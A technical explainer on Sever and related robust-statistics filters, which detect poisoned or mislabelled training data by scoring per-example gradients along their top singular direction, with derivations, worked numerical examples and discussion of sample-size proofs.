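# Sever and related methods: removing poisoned training data by filtering per-example gradients along their top singular direction

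## Why look at the direction of gradients to find poisoned data?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone inserts false examples into a model's training data, for instance by opening fake user accounts. Honest mistakes can do similar damage. In gene expression data, mislabelled samples and measurement errors produce groups of wrong points that resemble one another, and researchers remove them by hand with great effort. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) proposed an automatic filter for both cases. It fits a model and computes each training example's gradient, which describes how strongly and in which direction the example pulls on the fitted parameters. It then removes examples whose gradients extend unusually far along the direction in which the gradients vary most, and fits the model again. A short calculation about averages and variances, taken from the simpler problem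 of estimating a mean, explains why Sever looks at that direction.

### Training as a balance of gradients

A model's d adjustable numbers, called its parameters, form a vector w. The loss f_i(w) measures how badly the model with parameters w handles training example i. The per-example gradient ∇f_i(w) contains the slope of this loss with respect to each parameter, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss on example i fastest. Training adjusts w to lower the average loss over all n examples. Most training methods stop where the average of the per-example gradients is close to zero, because no small step from there lowers the average loss much.

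Linear regression is the standard example. With an input vector x_i, a response y_i and the loss ½(w·x_i − y_i)², the per-example gradient is x_i(w·x_i − y_i), the input multiplied by the prediction error. Setting the sum of these gradients to zero and solving for w gives the least-squares fit.

The learner's real aim is a low clean loss f̄(w), the expected loss on the uncorrupted distribution. Suppose that an attacker planted a fraction ε of the examples. Where training stops, the averages over the two groups satisfy

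(1 − ε) · (clean average gradient) + ε · (planted average gradient) = 0.

The loss on the clean examples could still be reduced, and training stops only because the planted examples' gradients cancel the clean ones. With ε = 1%, planted examples with an average gradient of length 99 can cancel a clean average gradient of length 1 in the opposite direction. At those parameters, the planted examples affect the model only through their average gradient, so they do no harm there if their gradients are zero or cancel one another, however odd the examples look. As Diakonikolas and colleagues put it, to do harm, the gradients of the outliers should be large and point systematically in a specific direction.

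Another advantage of gradients over raw inputs is that they depend on the label as well as the input. If an ordinary email is mislabeled, the input alone doesn't reveal the error. But in logistic regression, a common linear classifier, the email's gradient points in exactly the opposite direction from the one it would have with the right label.

### The adversary and the estimation problem

The threat model for Sever is ε-contamination. An adversary with unlimited computing power inspects n clean examples and replaces up to εn of them with anything it chooses. In a weaker model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each example comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution with probability ε. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, explains that Huber's adversary can only add points and must choose their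 distribution without seeing the sample, whereas the stronger adversary sees the sample and can also delete from it. Deleting clean points from one side biases the clean points that remain.

Robust mean estimation means estimating the mean of a high-dimensional distribution from an ε-contaminated sample. At any fixed w, the gradient of the clean loss is the mean of the clean per-example gradients, so estimating it from contaminated data is a robust mean estimation problem in which each point is a gradient.

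The problem is easy in one dimension. The ordinary average fails because an adversary can move it any distance by moving a single point far enough, but the median works. For a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance 1, the median's error is of order ε plus the usual sampling error. No estimator can improve on order ε, even with unlimited data, because an adversary can contaminate two bell curves whose means differ by about ε so that the resulting distributions are identical (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*).

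In d dimensions, the obvious extensions of the median are either inaccurate or hard to compute. Taking the median of each coordinate separately leaves an error of order ε in each one, and these errors combine into a distance of order ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can be equally far off. The Tukey median, a point with many data points on both sides of every plane through it, keeps the error at order ε, but computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. In *Robustness Meets Algorithms* (2021), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues knew of no one who had computed such estimates on a moderate-sized dataset with more than six dimensions. Huber complained in 1997 that the methods then available seemed unusable on a regression with a 2000-by-50 data matrix. According to Kamath, every method before 2016 either needed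 time exponential in the dimension or had an error that grew polynomially with it.

### Why length and loss are poor guides

Clean gradients are long in high dimension, which is a problem for the simpler method of discarding examples whose gradients are too long. If clean gradients have variance 1 in each of d perpendicular directions, their average squared distance from their mean is d, so a typical one lies about √d from the mean. For d = 10,000 that distance is 100, although the standard deviation along each of those directions is only 1. A length filter with a cutoff much below 100 would delete most of the clean data.

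An adversary who controls 1% of the examples can therefore give them all gradients at distance 100 in the same direction, which moves the average gradient by 1, or one standard deviation. In general the shift is ε√d, so ε must shrink like 1/√d to keep the shift below a fixed size. This is why Diakonikolas and colleagues say that naive outlier removal tolerates only a negligible fraction of corruptions.

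The adversary can also stay well inside the cutoff. Planted gradients at distance 50 shift the average by 0.5 and are half as long as clean ones, so a filter that removes the longest gradients would remove clean ones first. Also discarding suspiciously short gradients would not help, because the adversary could add random components in the other directions until each planted gradient had length 100. With enough planted examples, those components would nearly cancel in the average, leaving the shift of 0.5. Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude in the 2021 article that any method that checks for corruption only locally has this limitation, and that an effective one must use global properties of the dataset.

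Outliers at distance √d in random directions may be impossible to tell from clean points, but they barely move the mean because their contributions mostly cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore aim to find only the outliers that shift the mean substantially, rather than all of them. To have that effect, many points must produce errors in roughly the same direction, which they call a "conspiracy".

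Filtering by loss has a different defect, because training also reduces the loss on the planted examples. If they succeed in shifting the parameters, the model may end up fitting them well. Take a regression with a single input, where the loss is half the squared error. A planted example with x = 100 and a prediction error of 0.1 has a loss of 0.005 and a gradient magnitude of 10. A clean example with x = 1 and an error of 1 has a loss of 0.5 and a gradient magnitude of 1. A loss filter would discard the clean example and keep the planted one, despite its larger gradient. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that correlated outliers often have lower loss than the real data under the learned model.

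Random subsampling does not solve the problem either. RANSAC, a classical method, fits many models to small random subsets in the hope that one subset contains no outliers. But fitting d parameters takes at least d points. With 1% outliers and d = 1,000, the chance that a subset of that size contains no outliers is about 0.99^1000, or roughly 1 in 23,000.

### A shift in the mean must show in the variance

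The covariance matrix Σ of a set of vectors records how much they vary in every direction: along a unit vector v, the variance is vᵀΣv. Now let an adversary place a fraction ε of the gradients at distance D from the clean mean, all along v. The overall mean moves by εD. The clean gradients then lie on average εD from the new mean, and the planted ones lie (1 − ε)D from it on the other side. The extra variance along v is

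(1 − ε)(εD)² + ε((1 − ε)D)² = ε(1 − ε)D².

If we write the shift as s = εD, this becomes (1 − ε)s²/ε, or about s²/ε when ε is small. The smaller the group, the more variance it adds for a given shift. With ε = 1% and a clean variance of 1, the added variance is as follows.

| Shift of the mean | Distance of planted gradients | Variance added along v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.99 |
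| 0.5 | 50 | 24.75 |
| 1 | 100 | 99 |

The planted gradients at distance 50, which no length filter could catch, raise the variance along v from about 1 to nearly 26. Spreading them out does not reduce this increase, because the exact formula for the variance, which Diakonikolas and Kane use in their proof, adds a term for the covariance among the planted points that is never negative.

The defender does not know v in advance but can find it with linear algebra. The defender subtracts the average gradient from every per-example gradient and stacks the results as the rows of the centred gradient matrix G. The top singular vector of G is the unit direction along which the rows vary most, and it is also the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix. Standard software can compute it without searching through directions one at a time, which is the advantage over the Tukey median. Each example's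 outlier score τ_i is the squared projection of its centred gradient onto that vector. The score is about 2,450 for each example in the group at distance 50 and averages 1.25 for clean examples.

The calculation also works in reverse, to bound the damage from planted points. If the variance along the top singular vector exceeds the clean level by at most λ, the same is true in every direction, and the planted points can have moved the mean by only about √(ελ). The adversary can't add much to this by deleting clean points. If clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, removing a fraction ε of them moves their mean by at most about σ√ε. The total error is then of order σ√ε, which does not depend on the dimension d.

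No method can guarantee an error of smaller order than σ√ε under a variance bound alone. A clean distribution may have a fraction ε of its mass at distance σ/√ε, which contributes variance of about σ² and moves the mean by σ√ε. No estimator can distinguish that mass from planted points.

A small top variance rules out a large shift in the mean, but a large top variance does not prove that a shift has occurred, and the top direction need not be the direction of the shift. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) describes a decoy that exploits this. For example, suppose d = 10,000 and an adversary puts 0.1% of the points at distance 100 from the mean along one line, half on each side, and another 0.9% at distance 30 in a single perpendicular direction. The first group is the decoy. It adds a variance of 10 along its line without shifting the mean. The second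 group shifts the mean by 0.27 but adds a variance of only about 8, so the top singular vector lies along the decoy's line. The paper's algorithm handles this by keeping the top half of the principal directions and repeating the procedure inside that subspace. A filter can instead remove the decoy, whose points are also poisoned, and compute the top direction again. This is one reason such filters have to run more than once.

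### From robust means to Sever

Diakonikolas and Kane trace the idea of projecting onto the top eigenvector to Klivans, Long and Servedio, who used it in 2009 to learn linear classifiers from maliciously corrupted data. Because the 2009 filter removed only outliers and never clean points, it left an error that grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

In 2016 two groups independently gave the first efficient estimators whose error does not grow as √d. The error of Lai and colleagues' method grows only as √(log d). Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, removed the dependence on dimension, with an error of order ε√log(1/ε) for a Gaussian with known covariance. Their filter either accepts the sample mean or finds a direction along which to discard points, removing some corrupted points and almost no clean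 ones.

The 2016 algorithm was still a theoretical result. When Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues implemented it naively for *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), it removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios. They tuned the cutoffs on the data, reduced the number of samples the theory requires, and extended the filter to distributions known only to have variance at most σ² in every direction. The extension matters most for Sever, because the gradients of a real model need not follow a bell curve. For a Gaussian, the filter can cut where the tail contains more points than the bell curve allows. A variance bound doesn't give the shape of the tail, so the 2017 filter draws its cutoff at random, in a way that removes more corrupted points than clean ones in expectation. Its error is of order σ√ε.

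Sever followed in 2018, sharing five of its six authors with the 2017 paper, and appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2019. It applies the filter to gradients instead of data points. Sever lets the base learner, the ordinary training procedure, run until it stops, then filters only the gradients at the parameters it has reached. Diakonikolas and colleagues also analysed a more direct version, which runs ordinary gradient descent and replaces the average gradient at every step with a robust estimate. Sever filters less often because a round of filtering takes more computation than a step of gradient descent, and in their trials few of the rounds removed any points.

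## How does Sever work, step by step?

Sever alternates between ordinary training and filtering. Its inputs are the training losses f_1, …, f_n, a base learner and a number σ, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the clean gradients in every direction. It does not require ε, the share of planted examples.

Almost any training procedure can serve as the base learner. Diakonikolas and colleagues require only that it return an approximate stationary point of the average loss, meaning parameters from which no allowed direction lowers that average faster than a small rate γ. Stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small downhill steps using a few examples at a time, normally qualifies, and so does an exact least-squares solver. The full procedure is:

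```
S ← {1, …, n}
repeat
  1.  w    ← base learner run on the examples in S
  2.  g    ← average of ∇f_i(w) over S
  3.  G    ← matrix with one row, ∇f_i(w) − g, for each i in S
  4.  v    ← top singular vector of G
  5.  τ_i  ← ((∇f_i(w) − g) · v)²  for each i in S
  6.  if the average of τ_i over S is at most 12σ², return w
  7.  T    ← random number, uniform between 0 and the largest τ_i
  8.  S    ← the examples in S with τ_i < T
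```

Lines 6 to 8 are the filter. Line 6 differs from the published pseudocode, which contains an error (see "When to stop" below).

### One round of the loop

In the first round, the base learner trains on the whole dataset, including the planted examples. The filter then removes examples permanently, and each later round trains on those that remain. The more direct version, which estimates the gradient robustly at every training step, filters the whole dataset afresh each time, regardless of earlier removals. Sever needs less computation and works with interchangeable base learners, so Diakonikolas and colleagues could use fast, specialised solvers for regression and classification.

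Lines 2 and 3 centre the gradients. If the base learner has found an exact minimum that isn't constrained by a limit on the parameters, the average gradient is already zero and centring changes nothing. Centring matters when training stops early or when w lies on the boundary of the allowed region. It also cancels the effect of a regularisation penalty, a term that discourages large parameters, because the penalty adds the same vector to every example's gradient.

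Line 4 uses only one singular vector of G, so Sever doesn't have to compute the others or build the d-by-d covariance matrix. A common way to find that vector is the power method, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by G and then by the transpose of G. Each repetition stretches the vector most along the direction in which the gradients vary most, so the vector gradually turns towards v. An approximate answer is enough according to the University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025), a set of course notes on filtering. Any direction whose variance is at least a fixed fraction 1 − δ of the maximum works, though the constants in the guarantee get somewhat worse. Finding one takes time of order (nd log d)/δ, which is not much more than the time to read the nd entries of G.

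The average of the scores in line 5 is the variance along v, which is the largest variance in any direction. If this variance is small, no group of examples can be shifting the average gradient far, and Sever returns w. Otherwise, the filter removes some examples and Sever runs the base learner again on the rest.

### The random cut

The filter removes example i when T is at most τ_i. Since T is uniform between 0 and the largest score τ_max, this happens with probability τ_i/τ_max. If the largest score is 200, the filter always removes an example with that score, removes an example with a score of 100 half the time, and removes an example with a score of 2 1% of the time.

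The expected number of examples a group loses is therefore the group's total score divided by τ_max. If the planted examples account for more than half of the total score, the filter removes more planted examples than clean ones on average. The proof of Sever's guarantee depends on showing that the planted examples account for at least half of the total score whenever the average score is above the threshold.

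A fixed cutoff would be easier to exploit than a random one. Suppose the filter always removed examples with scores above 100. A bound on the variance still allows a few clean examples to have large scores, so suppose 100 of them score 101. An adversary who knows the rule can give 1,000 planted examples a score of 99, and the filter will remove the 100 clean examples and keep every planted one. A random cutoff between 0 and 101 falls at or below 99 in 98% of draws, and in those draws the filter removes all 1,000 planted examples along with the 100 clean ones. The adversary can't know the cutoff in advance, because the filter draws it after the scores are computed.

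Using one T for all examples has a drawback. An unlucky low draw removes a large part of the clean data at once. Diakonikolas and Kane describe two alternatives that treat each example the same on average:

- **Independent removal.** The filter makes a separate random decision for each example, again with probability τ_i/τ_max. The numbers removed then vary less from run to run, and a careful analysis brings the chance of failure down to a level that shrinks exponentially with the number of planted examples.
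- **Reweighting.** Every example has a weight, and the filter multiplies it by 1 − τ_i/τ_max. This involves no chance at all, but a round may eliminate only the single example with the largest score, so the procedure may need as many rounds as there are planted examples.

Diakonikolas and Kane still see advantages in the single threshold. They report that it typically finishes within a small constant number of rounds on real datasets with planted outliers. They also argue that its variability can help, since the chance of a worse result than the theory guarantees comes with a matching chance of a better one. Someone who trains a model only once may still get the worse result, and a user worried about that could choose independent removal instead.

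### When to stop

In the first version of the paper, from March 2018, Diakonikolas and colleagues print the stopping rule as

Σ_i τ_i ≤ c · σ, for some constant c > 1,

and the version of May 2019 has the same line. The rule cannot be right as printed, for two reasons. The left side is a sum, which grows with the number of examples, while the right side stays fixed. And a score is a squared quantity, so the threshold has to involve σ² instead of σ. To see why, multiply every loss by 10. This changes nothing about which examples are suspicious, but the gradients and σ grow tenfold while the scores grow a hundredfold, so the printed rule could give a different answer.

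The proof shows what the rule should be. It works with the average score over S. It prints the threshold for that average as 12σ, but a later step bounds the average clean score by 6σ² and needs this to be at most half of the overall average, which requires 12σ². The corrected rule is therefore to stop if

(1/|S|) · Σ_{i in S} τ_i ≤ 12σ².

Other published versions of the filter also test the average score. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) restates Sever for linear regression and compares the average score with a multiple of a squared σ. In the University of Washington notes, the filter stops when the largest variance in any direction, which equals the average score, is at most a constant. *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (2023) describes the standard filter as comparing the average score of all points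 with a known bound on the average over the clean ones. The error in the pseudocode is one of notation and doesn't affect Sever's guarantee, but a program that follows the pseudocode literally deletes almost all of its data, as the example below shows.

The number of rounds depends on the data. Every round except the last removes at least the example with the largest score, because T cannot exceed that score, so the loop ends within n rounds. Sever recomputes the scores after every cut, so a faster bound that holds for fixed scores does not carry over to it. With fixed scores, each random cut would halve their range on average, and the number of cuts would grow only with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest scores. An adversary can also prolong the process deliberately by spreading outliers over many perpendicular directions. According to the University of Washington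 notes, the filter checks only one direction at a time, so it has to deal with each direction in turn.

### A worked example

Suppose the loss on a point x_i is half its squared distance from w, f_i(w) = ½‖w − x_i‖². The per-example gradient is then w − x_i. The average loss is lowest when w is the mean of the points, so in this case the base learner computes a mean, and Sever becomes a method of robust mean estimation.

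The data consist of 9,000 clean points and 1,000 outliers in 400 dimensions, so ε = 10%. The clean points come from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The adversary puts all the outliers at a single point on the first axis, at distance 15 from the origin.

The user also has to supply σ². The true variance is 1, but in a finite sample the variance in some direction is always higher by chance. For 9,000 points in 400 dimensions, the largest variance is about (1 + √(400/9,000))² ≈ 1.47. Setting σ² = 1.5 covers this and gives a threshold of 12 × 1.5 = 18.

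In the first round, the base learner returns the mean of all 10,000 points, which lies at 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 on the first axis instead of 0. The outliers stretch the data along that axis, so the top singular vector points almost exactly along it. Each outlier is 15 − 1.5 = 13.5 from the mean and has a score of 13.5² ≈ 182. Clean points have an average score of 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, where 1 is their variance and 1.5² comes from the shift of the mean. The table compares this attack with a milder one with outliers at distance 10.

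| | Outliers at distance 15 | Outliers at distance 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Score of each outlier | 182.25 | 81 |
| Average score of clean points | 3.25 | 2 |
| Average score of all points | 21.15 | 9.9 |
| Decision at the threshold of 18 | remove points | stop |

For outliers at distance 15, the average score of 21.15 exceeds 18, so the filter draws T between 0 and 182.25. All the outliers have the largest score, so the filter removes them whatever the value of T. It also removes about 160 clean points on average (9,000 × 3.25/182.25).

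The number of clean points removed varies widely around that average. The largest clean score in such a sample is about 27, so in roughly 85% of runs T falls above every clean score and the filter removes only the outliers. In the other 15% it removes about 1,100 clean points on average. About one run in 180 has a T below 1. A cut at exactly 1 would delete about 6,300 clean points and leave only those between 0.5 and 2.5 on the first axis. Their mean is about 1.1, so such a run would repair little of the damage. Removing points independently would delete about 160 clean points in every run and move the mean by less than 0.02.

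After a typical first round, only the 9,000 clean points are left. The base learner computes their mean, which lies about 0.21 from the true mean because of sampling error. The average score is about 1.47, far below 18, so Sever returns that mean.

With the printed rule, the filter would not stop there, because the sum of the scores is about 13,000 and 12σ is only 14.7. These clean points lie so far apart in 400 dimensions that the sum stays above 250 for any subset of two or more. The filter would therefore continue until at most one point remained.

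Filtering by length would shift the mean further here, because the clean points lie about 20 from the shifted mean and the outliers only 13.5. Removing the 1,000 farthest points would delete only clean ones and raise the shift from 1.5 to about 1.67.

The milder attack shows a limit of Sever itself. With the outliers at distance 10, the average score is 9.9, which is below the threshold of 18. The filter therefore stops without removing anything, and the mean stays wrong by 1.0, five times the sampling error. This happens even though the outliers are easy to see along the first axis, where they score 81 and no clean point in a typical sample scores much above 22. The adversary could shift the mean by almost 1.4 without having any outliers removed, because the average score reaches 18 only when the outliers are about 13.8 from the origin.

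The constant 12 comes from a proof that isn't optimized to keep it small. The University of Washington notes prove a guarantee for the reweighting filter with a threshold of 11 when the clean variance is at most 2 and ε is at most 10%. That threshold is 5.5 times the variance bound, or 8.25 in this example. The average score of 9.9 exceeds it, so this filter would reduce the weight of the outliers at distance 10 to zero. An adversary could then leave a shift of at most about 0.9. A tighter threshold reduces the possible shift but can't eliminate it, because the filter has to tolerate as much variance as clean data might have.

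### Linear regression

In the mean example, changing w adds the same vector to every gradient, so the centred gradients stay the same. The scores therefore change after refitting only because points have been removed. In most models, the scores depend much more on w.

In linear regression, the average gradient is zero at the least-squares fit, so row i of G is simply the per-example gradient x_i(w·x_i − y_i), and the outlier score is

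τ_i = (v·x_i)² · (w·x_i − y_i)².

The first factor measures how far the input extends along v, and the second is the squared prediction error. An example gets a high score only if both factors are large or one is very large. An extreme input scores zero if the model predicts its response exactly.

The second factor also explains why Sever has to train again each time it removes examples. Removing them changes w, which changes the prediction errors and therefore the scores, and usually v as well. An example that the poisoned model fitted well may have a large error under the next model. Some outliers can therefore go undetected until the filter has removed others.

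### The simpler version used in practice

The theory covers the version of the algorithm with the random cut, but Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version in their experiments. It runs for r rounds, and in each round it sorts the examples by outlier score and removes the top fraction p, with no random cut and no test of the average score. Their released MATLAB code has a filter of this kind, which projects the gradients onto their top principal component and removes points according to the size of their projections.

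In this version, the user no longer has to supply σ but has to choose p and r, and a sensible choice depends on ε. In the regression experiments, r was 4 and p was ε/2, so the filter removed about twice as many examples as there were outliers. The experimenters knew ε because they had planted the outliers themselves, but a user with a dataset of unknown quality would have to guess it.

For classification, Sever ran the filter separately within each class, centring the gradients on that class's own average, which improved performance. The improvement makes sense because the average gradients of the two classes in a linear classifier usually point in different directions. This difference adds variance even when all the data are clean, and it could hide the variance that planted examples add.

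Filtering by class calls for a larger p when the classes are unequal, since an attacker could put all the planted examples in the smaller one. With n₊ examples in one class and n₋ in the other, Diakonikolas and colleagues set

p = (n₊ + n₋)/min(n₊, n₋) · ε/r,

with r = 2. If the smaller class contains a quarter of the data, the first factor is 4 and each round removes a fraction 2ε of each class. Planted examples that all belong to the smaller class make up about 4ε of it, so two rounds can remove them all if the scores rank them first. The price is that the filter removes the same fraction from the larger class, where there may be nothing to find.

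In the 400-dimensional example with ε = 10%, the regression settings give p = 5% and r = 4, so each of the four rounds removes about 500 points. Suppose each removes exactly 500. The outliers at distance 15 have the highest scores, so the first two rounds remove all 1,000 of them. The last two rounds then remove 1,000 clean points, because this version has no test for whether outliers remain. Sever with the random cut removes about 160 clean points on average and stops by itself.

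The fixed-fraction version, however, does better against the outliers at distance 10. Their score of 81 is again higher than any clean score, so this version removes all of them in two rounds, while the version with the 12σ² threshold removes none. The fixed-fraction version uses only the ranking of the scores, not their size, so it gives the user no assurance at the end. When the threshold version stops, the average score is known to be small, and the guarantee depends on that. After r rounds of fixed removal, the top variance may still be large, and the user has to compute it separately to find out.

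## What must be true of the clean gradients?

Sever's guarantee requires the data to contain a good set of at least (1 − ε)n uncorrupted examples that satisfies two conditions at every parameter value w in the allowed region. First, the per-example gradients in the good set have variance at most σ² in every direction. Second, their average lies within σ√ε of ∇f̄(w), the gradient of the clean loss. The good set is used only in the proof, so the user never has to find it.

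The covariance condition puts few limits on the shape of the distribution, and a few clean gradients may lie far from the mean. With 10,000 examples and σ = 1, a single one can be about 100 away. For a finite dataset, a large enough σ satisfies the condition at any one w, but a larger σ raises both the filter's threshold, 12σ², and the remaining error, which is of order σ√ε.

The mean condition concerns sampling error, which exists even without an attack. The average of n clean gradients in d dimensions typically misses the true mean by up to σ√(d/n). Keeping this error below σ√ε takes about d/ε examples, or 4,000 for d = 400 and ε = 10%. Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* that Sever's analysis accounts for statistical error in the required sample size, not in the error bound. The theorem therefore gives no bound when there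 are too few examples.

The conditions must hold at every w because Sever computes gradients at the parameters where the base learner stops, and the adversary can influence those parameters. They may be far from w*, the parameters with the lowest clean loss.

### Squared loss

In linear regression, clean gradients vary more as w moves away from w*. Suppose clean responses follow y = w*·x + e, where the noise e has mean 0 and variance η² and is independent of x. With u = w − w* for the error in the parameters, the prediction error is u·x − e. Under the loss ½(w·x − y)², the per-example gradient is

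∇f(w) = (u·x)x − e x.

To find its spread along a unit vector v, project it onto v, square the result and take the average. The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero whatever the input, which leaves

E[(v·∇f(w))²] = E[(u·x)²(v·x)²] + η² E[(v·x)²].

The variance along v cannot exceed this quantity. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that the inputs satisfy E[(v·x)²] ≤ s² and E[(v·x)⁴] ≤ Cs⁴ in every direction, for some constant C. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the first term to Cs⁴‖u‖², so

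variance along v ≤ η²s² + Cs⁴‖w − w*‖².

(Their own bound is four times as large because they define the loss without the factor ½.)

The noise contributes the first term, which is present even at the right parameters. The second term comes from the model's own error and grows without limit, so no single σ works for all w unless the allowed region is bounded. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore also prove their theorem under a looser assumption that replaces σ in both conditions with

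σ₀ + σ₁‖w − w*‖.

The bound above fits this form with σ₀ = ηs and σ₁ = √C·s².

The fourth-moment assumption is necessary because the gradient is quadratic in the input when w differs from w*, so its variance involves the input's fourth power. If the inputs follow Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, the gradient variance is finite at w* and infinite at every other w.

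For standard normal inputs, the largest variance in any direction is exactly η² + 2‖w − w*‖². The table uses η = 0.1, the noise level in the synthetic regression data of Diakonikolas and colleagues.

| Distance from w* | Largest clean variance | Threshold 12σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 6.12 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 24.12 |

Their attack on regression drives the fit to w = 0. If w* has length 1, the largest variance of the clean gradients is about 200 times as high there as at w*. A single σ for the whole region has to allow for this larger variance, so the filter uses a threshold of 24 even close to w*, where 0.12 would be enough.

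If the clean losses curve upward strongly enough compared with σ₁√ε, the user can run Sever repeatedly. After each run, the user draws a smaller region around the result and runs Sever again inside it with a smaller σ. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the initial radius.

### Losses with a bounded slope

Linear classifiers avoid this problem if their loss has a bounded slope. Their loss on an example has the form φ(w·x), where φ depends on the label, so the per-example gradient is

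∇f(w) = φ′(w·x) x.

If the slope φ′ always lies between −1 and 1, the gradient's component along any direction v is no larger in size than the input's. The gradient's variance along v is then at most E[(v·x)²] at every w. It is therefore enough to bound the inputs' average square in each direction (loosely, their covariance), without fourth moments or any dependence on w*.

Logistic loss and the hinge loss of support vector machines both have bounded slopes. The slope of logistic loss is between −1 and 1 and approaches zero for examples that the model classifies correctly with confidence. Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) for labels y = ±1, has slope −y when y(w·x) is below 1 and slope 0 when it is above 1. Squared loss differs because its slope is the prediction error, which can be arbitrarily large.

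The mean condition is harder to establish for these classifiers. Diakonikolas and colleagues were unsure how to prove that it holds at every w with a reasonable number of examples, so they replaced it with two easier requirements. The average gradient of the good set needs to be accurate only at w*, and its average loss must be close to the clean loss at every w. For convex losses, these two requirements are enough to bound the excess loss. If the inputs satisfy E[(v·x)²] ≤ 1 in every direction, about d·log(dr/ε)/ε examples meet the requirements with probability 90%, where r is the radius of the allowed region.

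Neural networks do not get the same benefit from logistic loss. By the chain rule, a network's per-example gradient is the slope of the loss multiplied by the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters w. In a linear model the output gradient is the input, which doesn't depend on w, but in a network it changes with w, and bounding the slope of the loss does not limit it.

### How many examples make the conditions hold?

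For general losses, Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that no clean example deviates too far from the average. Let L be an upper limit on the length of ∇f(w) − ∇f̄(w) for every clean example and every w. They also assume that these deviations change smoothly with w. Their original claim is that both conditions then hold with high probability for about

n ≈ dL²/(εσ²)

examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The informal statement in the body of their paper leaves out L, which appears only in the appendix.

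The proof first bounds the probability that the sample's mean or variance is far from its true value for one parameter value w and one direction v. It then repeats this over a fine grid of parameter values and directions, and uses smoothness to extend the bound to the points in between. The number of grid points is exponential in d, so the probability of failure at each point must be exponentially small in d, which is why the sample size has a factor of d.

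Gao and colleagues argue that this proof misapplies a standard probability bound, Hoeffding's inequality, and that the correct requirement is

n ≈ dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴.

Gao, Lowy and colleagues posted the new proof in 2024, in the full version of their paper. The additional term comes from checking the variance. The squared projections lie between 0 and L², and their average must stay near σ². Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the values, gives a failure probability of about exp(−nσ⁴/L⁴) at each grid point.

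However, Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a Chernoff bound at this step. The multiplicative version of that bound also uses the squares' nonnegativity and small average, and it gives exp(−nσ²/L²), as they state. The L⁴ term therefore seems to come from the inequality that Gao and colleagues chose, and the original figure appears to be right.

The difference is large in high dimensions. If gradients have variance σ² in every direction, they typically lie about σ√d from their mean, so L² is at least dσ². The table uses L² = dσ², d = 400 and ε = 10%, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

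| Setting | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean condition at a single w | d/ε | 4,000 |
| Linear classifier with bounded slope | d/ε | 4,000 |
| General loss, original claim | dL²/(εσ²) | 1.6 million |
| General loss, Gao and colleagues | dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴ | 65.6 million |
| Linear regression | d⁵/ε² | 10¹⁵ |

The figure for linear regression comes from a separate proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues, which has to control fourth moments. The proof excludes very long inputs from the good set, then requires the sample to match the true tail probabilities in every direction to within ε/d². Achieving that accuracy in all directions simultaneously takes about d·(d²/ε)² examples. The method is crude, and it requires far more examples than any real dataset contains. Their drug discovery data have 3,084 training examples in 410 dimensions. With 10% outliers, even d/ε would be 4,100, which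 is more than the number of training examples, so the evidence that Sever works on such data has to come from experiments.

Another objection from Gao and colleagues does not depend on which inequality is right: L can be infinite. Their example is the loss

f_x(w) = −½x‖w‖², for ‖w‖ ≤ D,

where x is a random number from a normal distribution. The per-example gradient is −xw. Its variance is at most D² times the variance of x, so the covariance condition is reasonable. The clean loss, −½E[x]‖w‖², is smooth. But x can be arbitrarily large, so no finite L exists and the sample-size result does not apply.

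A finite L is sufficient for Sever's two conditions but not necessary, and they can still hold in this example. The gradient's deviation from its mean is w times the deviation of x from its mean, so the same examples are extreme at every w. Roughly 1/ε examples are enough to estimate the mean of x as accurately as the mean condition requires, and the variance is as easy to control. The robust mean example with 400 dimensions is similar, because normally distributed points have no maximum length either.

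Gao and colleagues also object that Sever needs each individual loss to be smooth, since they know of no efficient algorithm that finds approximate stationary points without smoothness. In their example, half the losses in the population are h + g and half are h − g, where h is smooth and g is not. The clean loss is the average, h, which is smooth even though no individual loss is. The objection is fair for general losses, but Diakonikolas and colleagues cover the hinge loss, which has a kink, in a separate analysis of linear classifiers.

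### One good set for all parameters, or one for each?

L appears in the general result because Sever needs a single good set that works at every w. Gao and colleagues call this a uniform good set. A pointwise good set, the weaker alternative, may contain different examples at different w.

Pointwise good sets are much easier to obtain. At a fixed w, the proof can leave out the few clean examples with the most extreme gradients. Bounded covariance and roughly d/ε examples are then enough, regardless of L. Gao and colleagues take this result from Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia and use it to build an algorithm that needs only about d/ε examples. A uniform good set must be the same at every w, so the proof can't leave out an example only where its gradient is extreme. The general proof for Sever therefore keeps every uncorrupted example in the good set and uses L to limit how extreme their gradients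 can be. The proofs for regression and linear classifiers can leave out examples with very long inputs, because an input's length doesn't depend on w.

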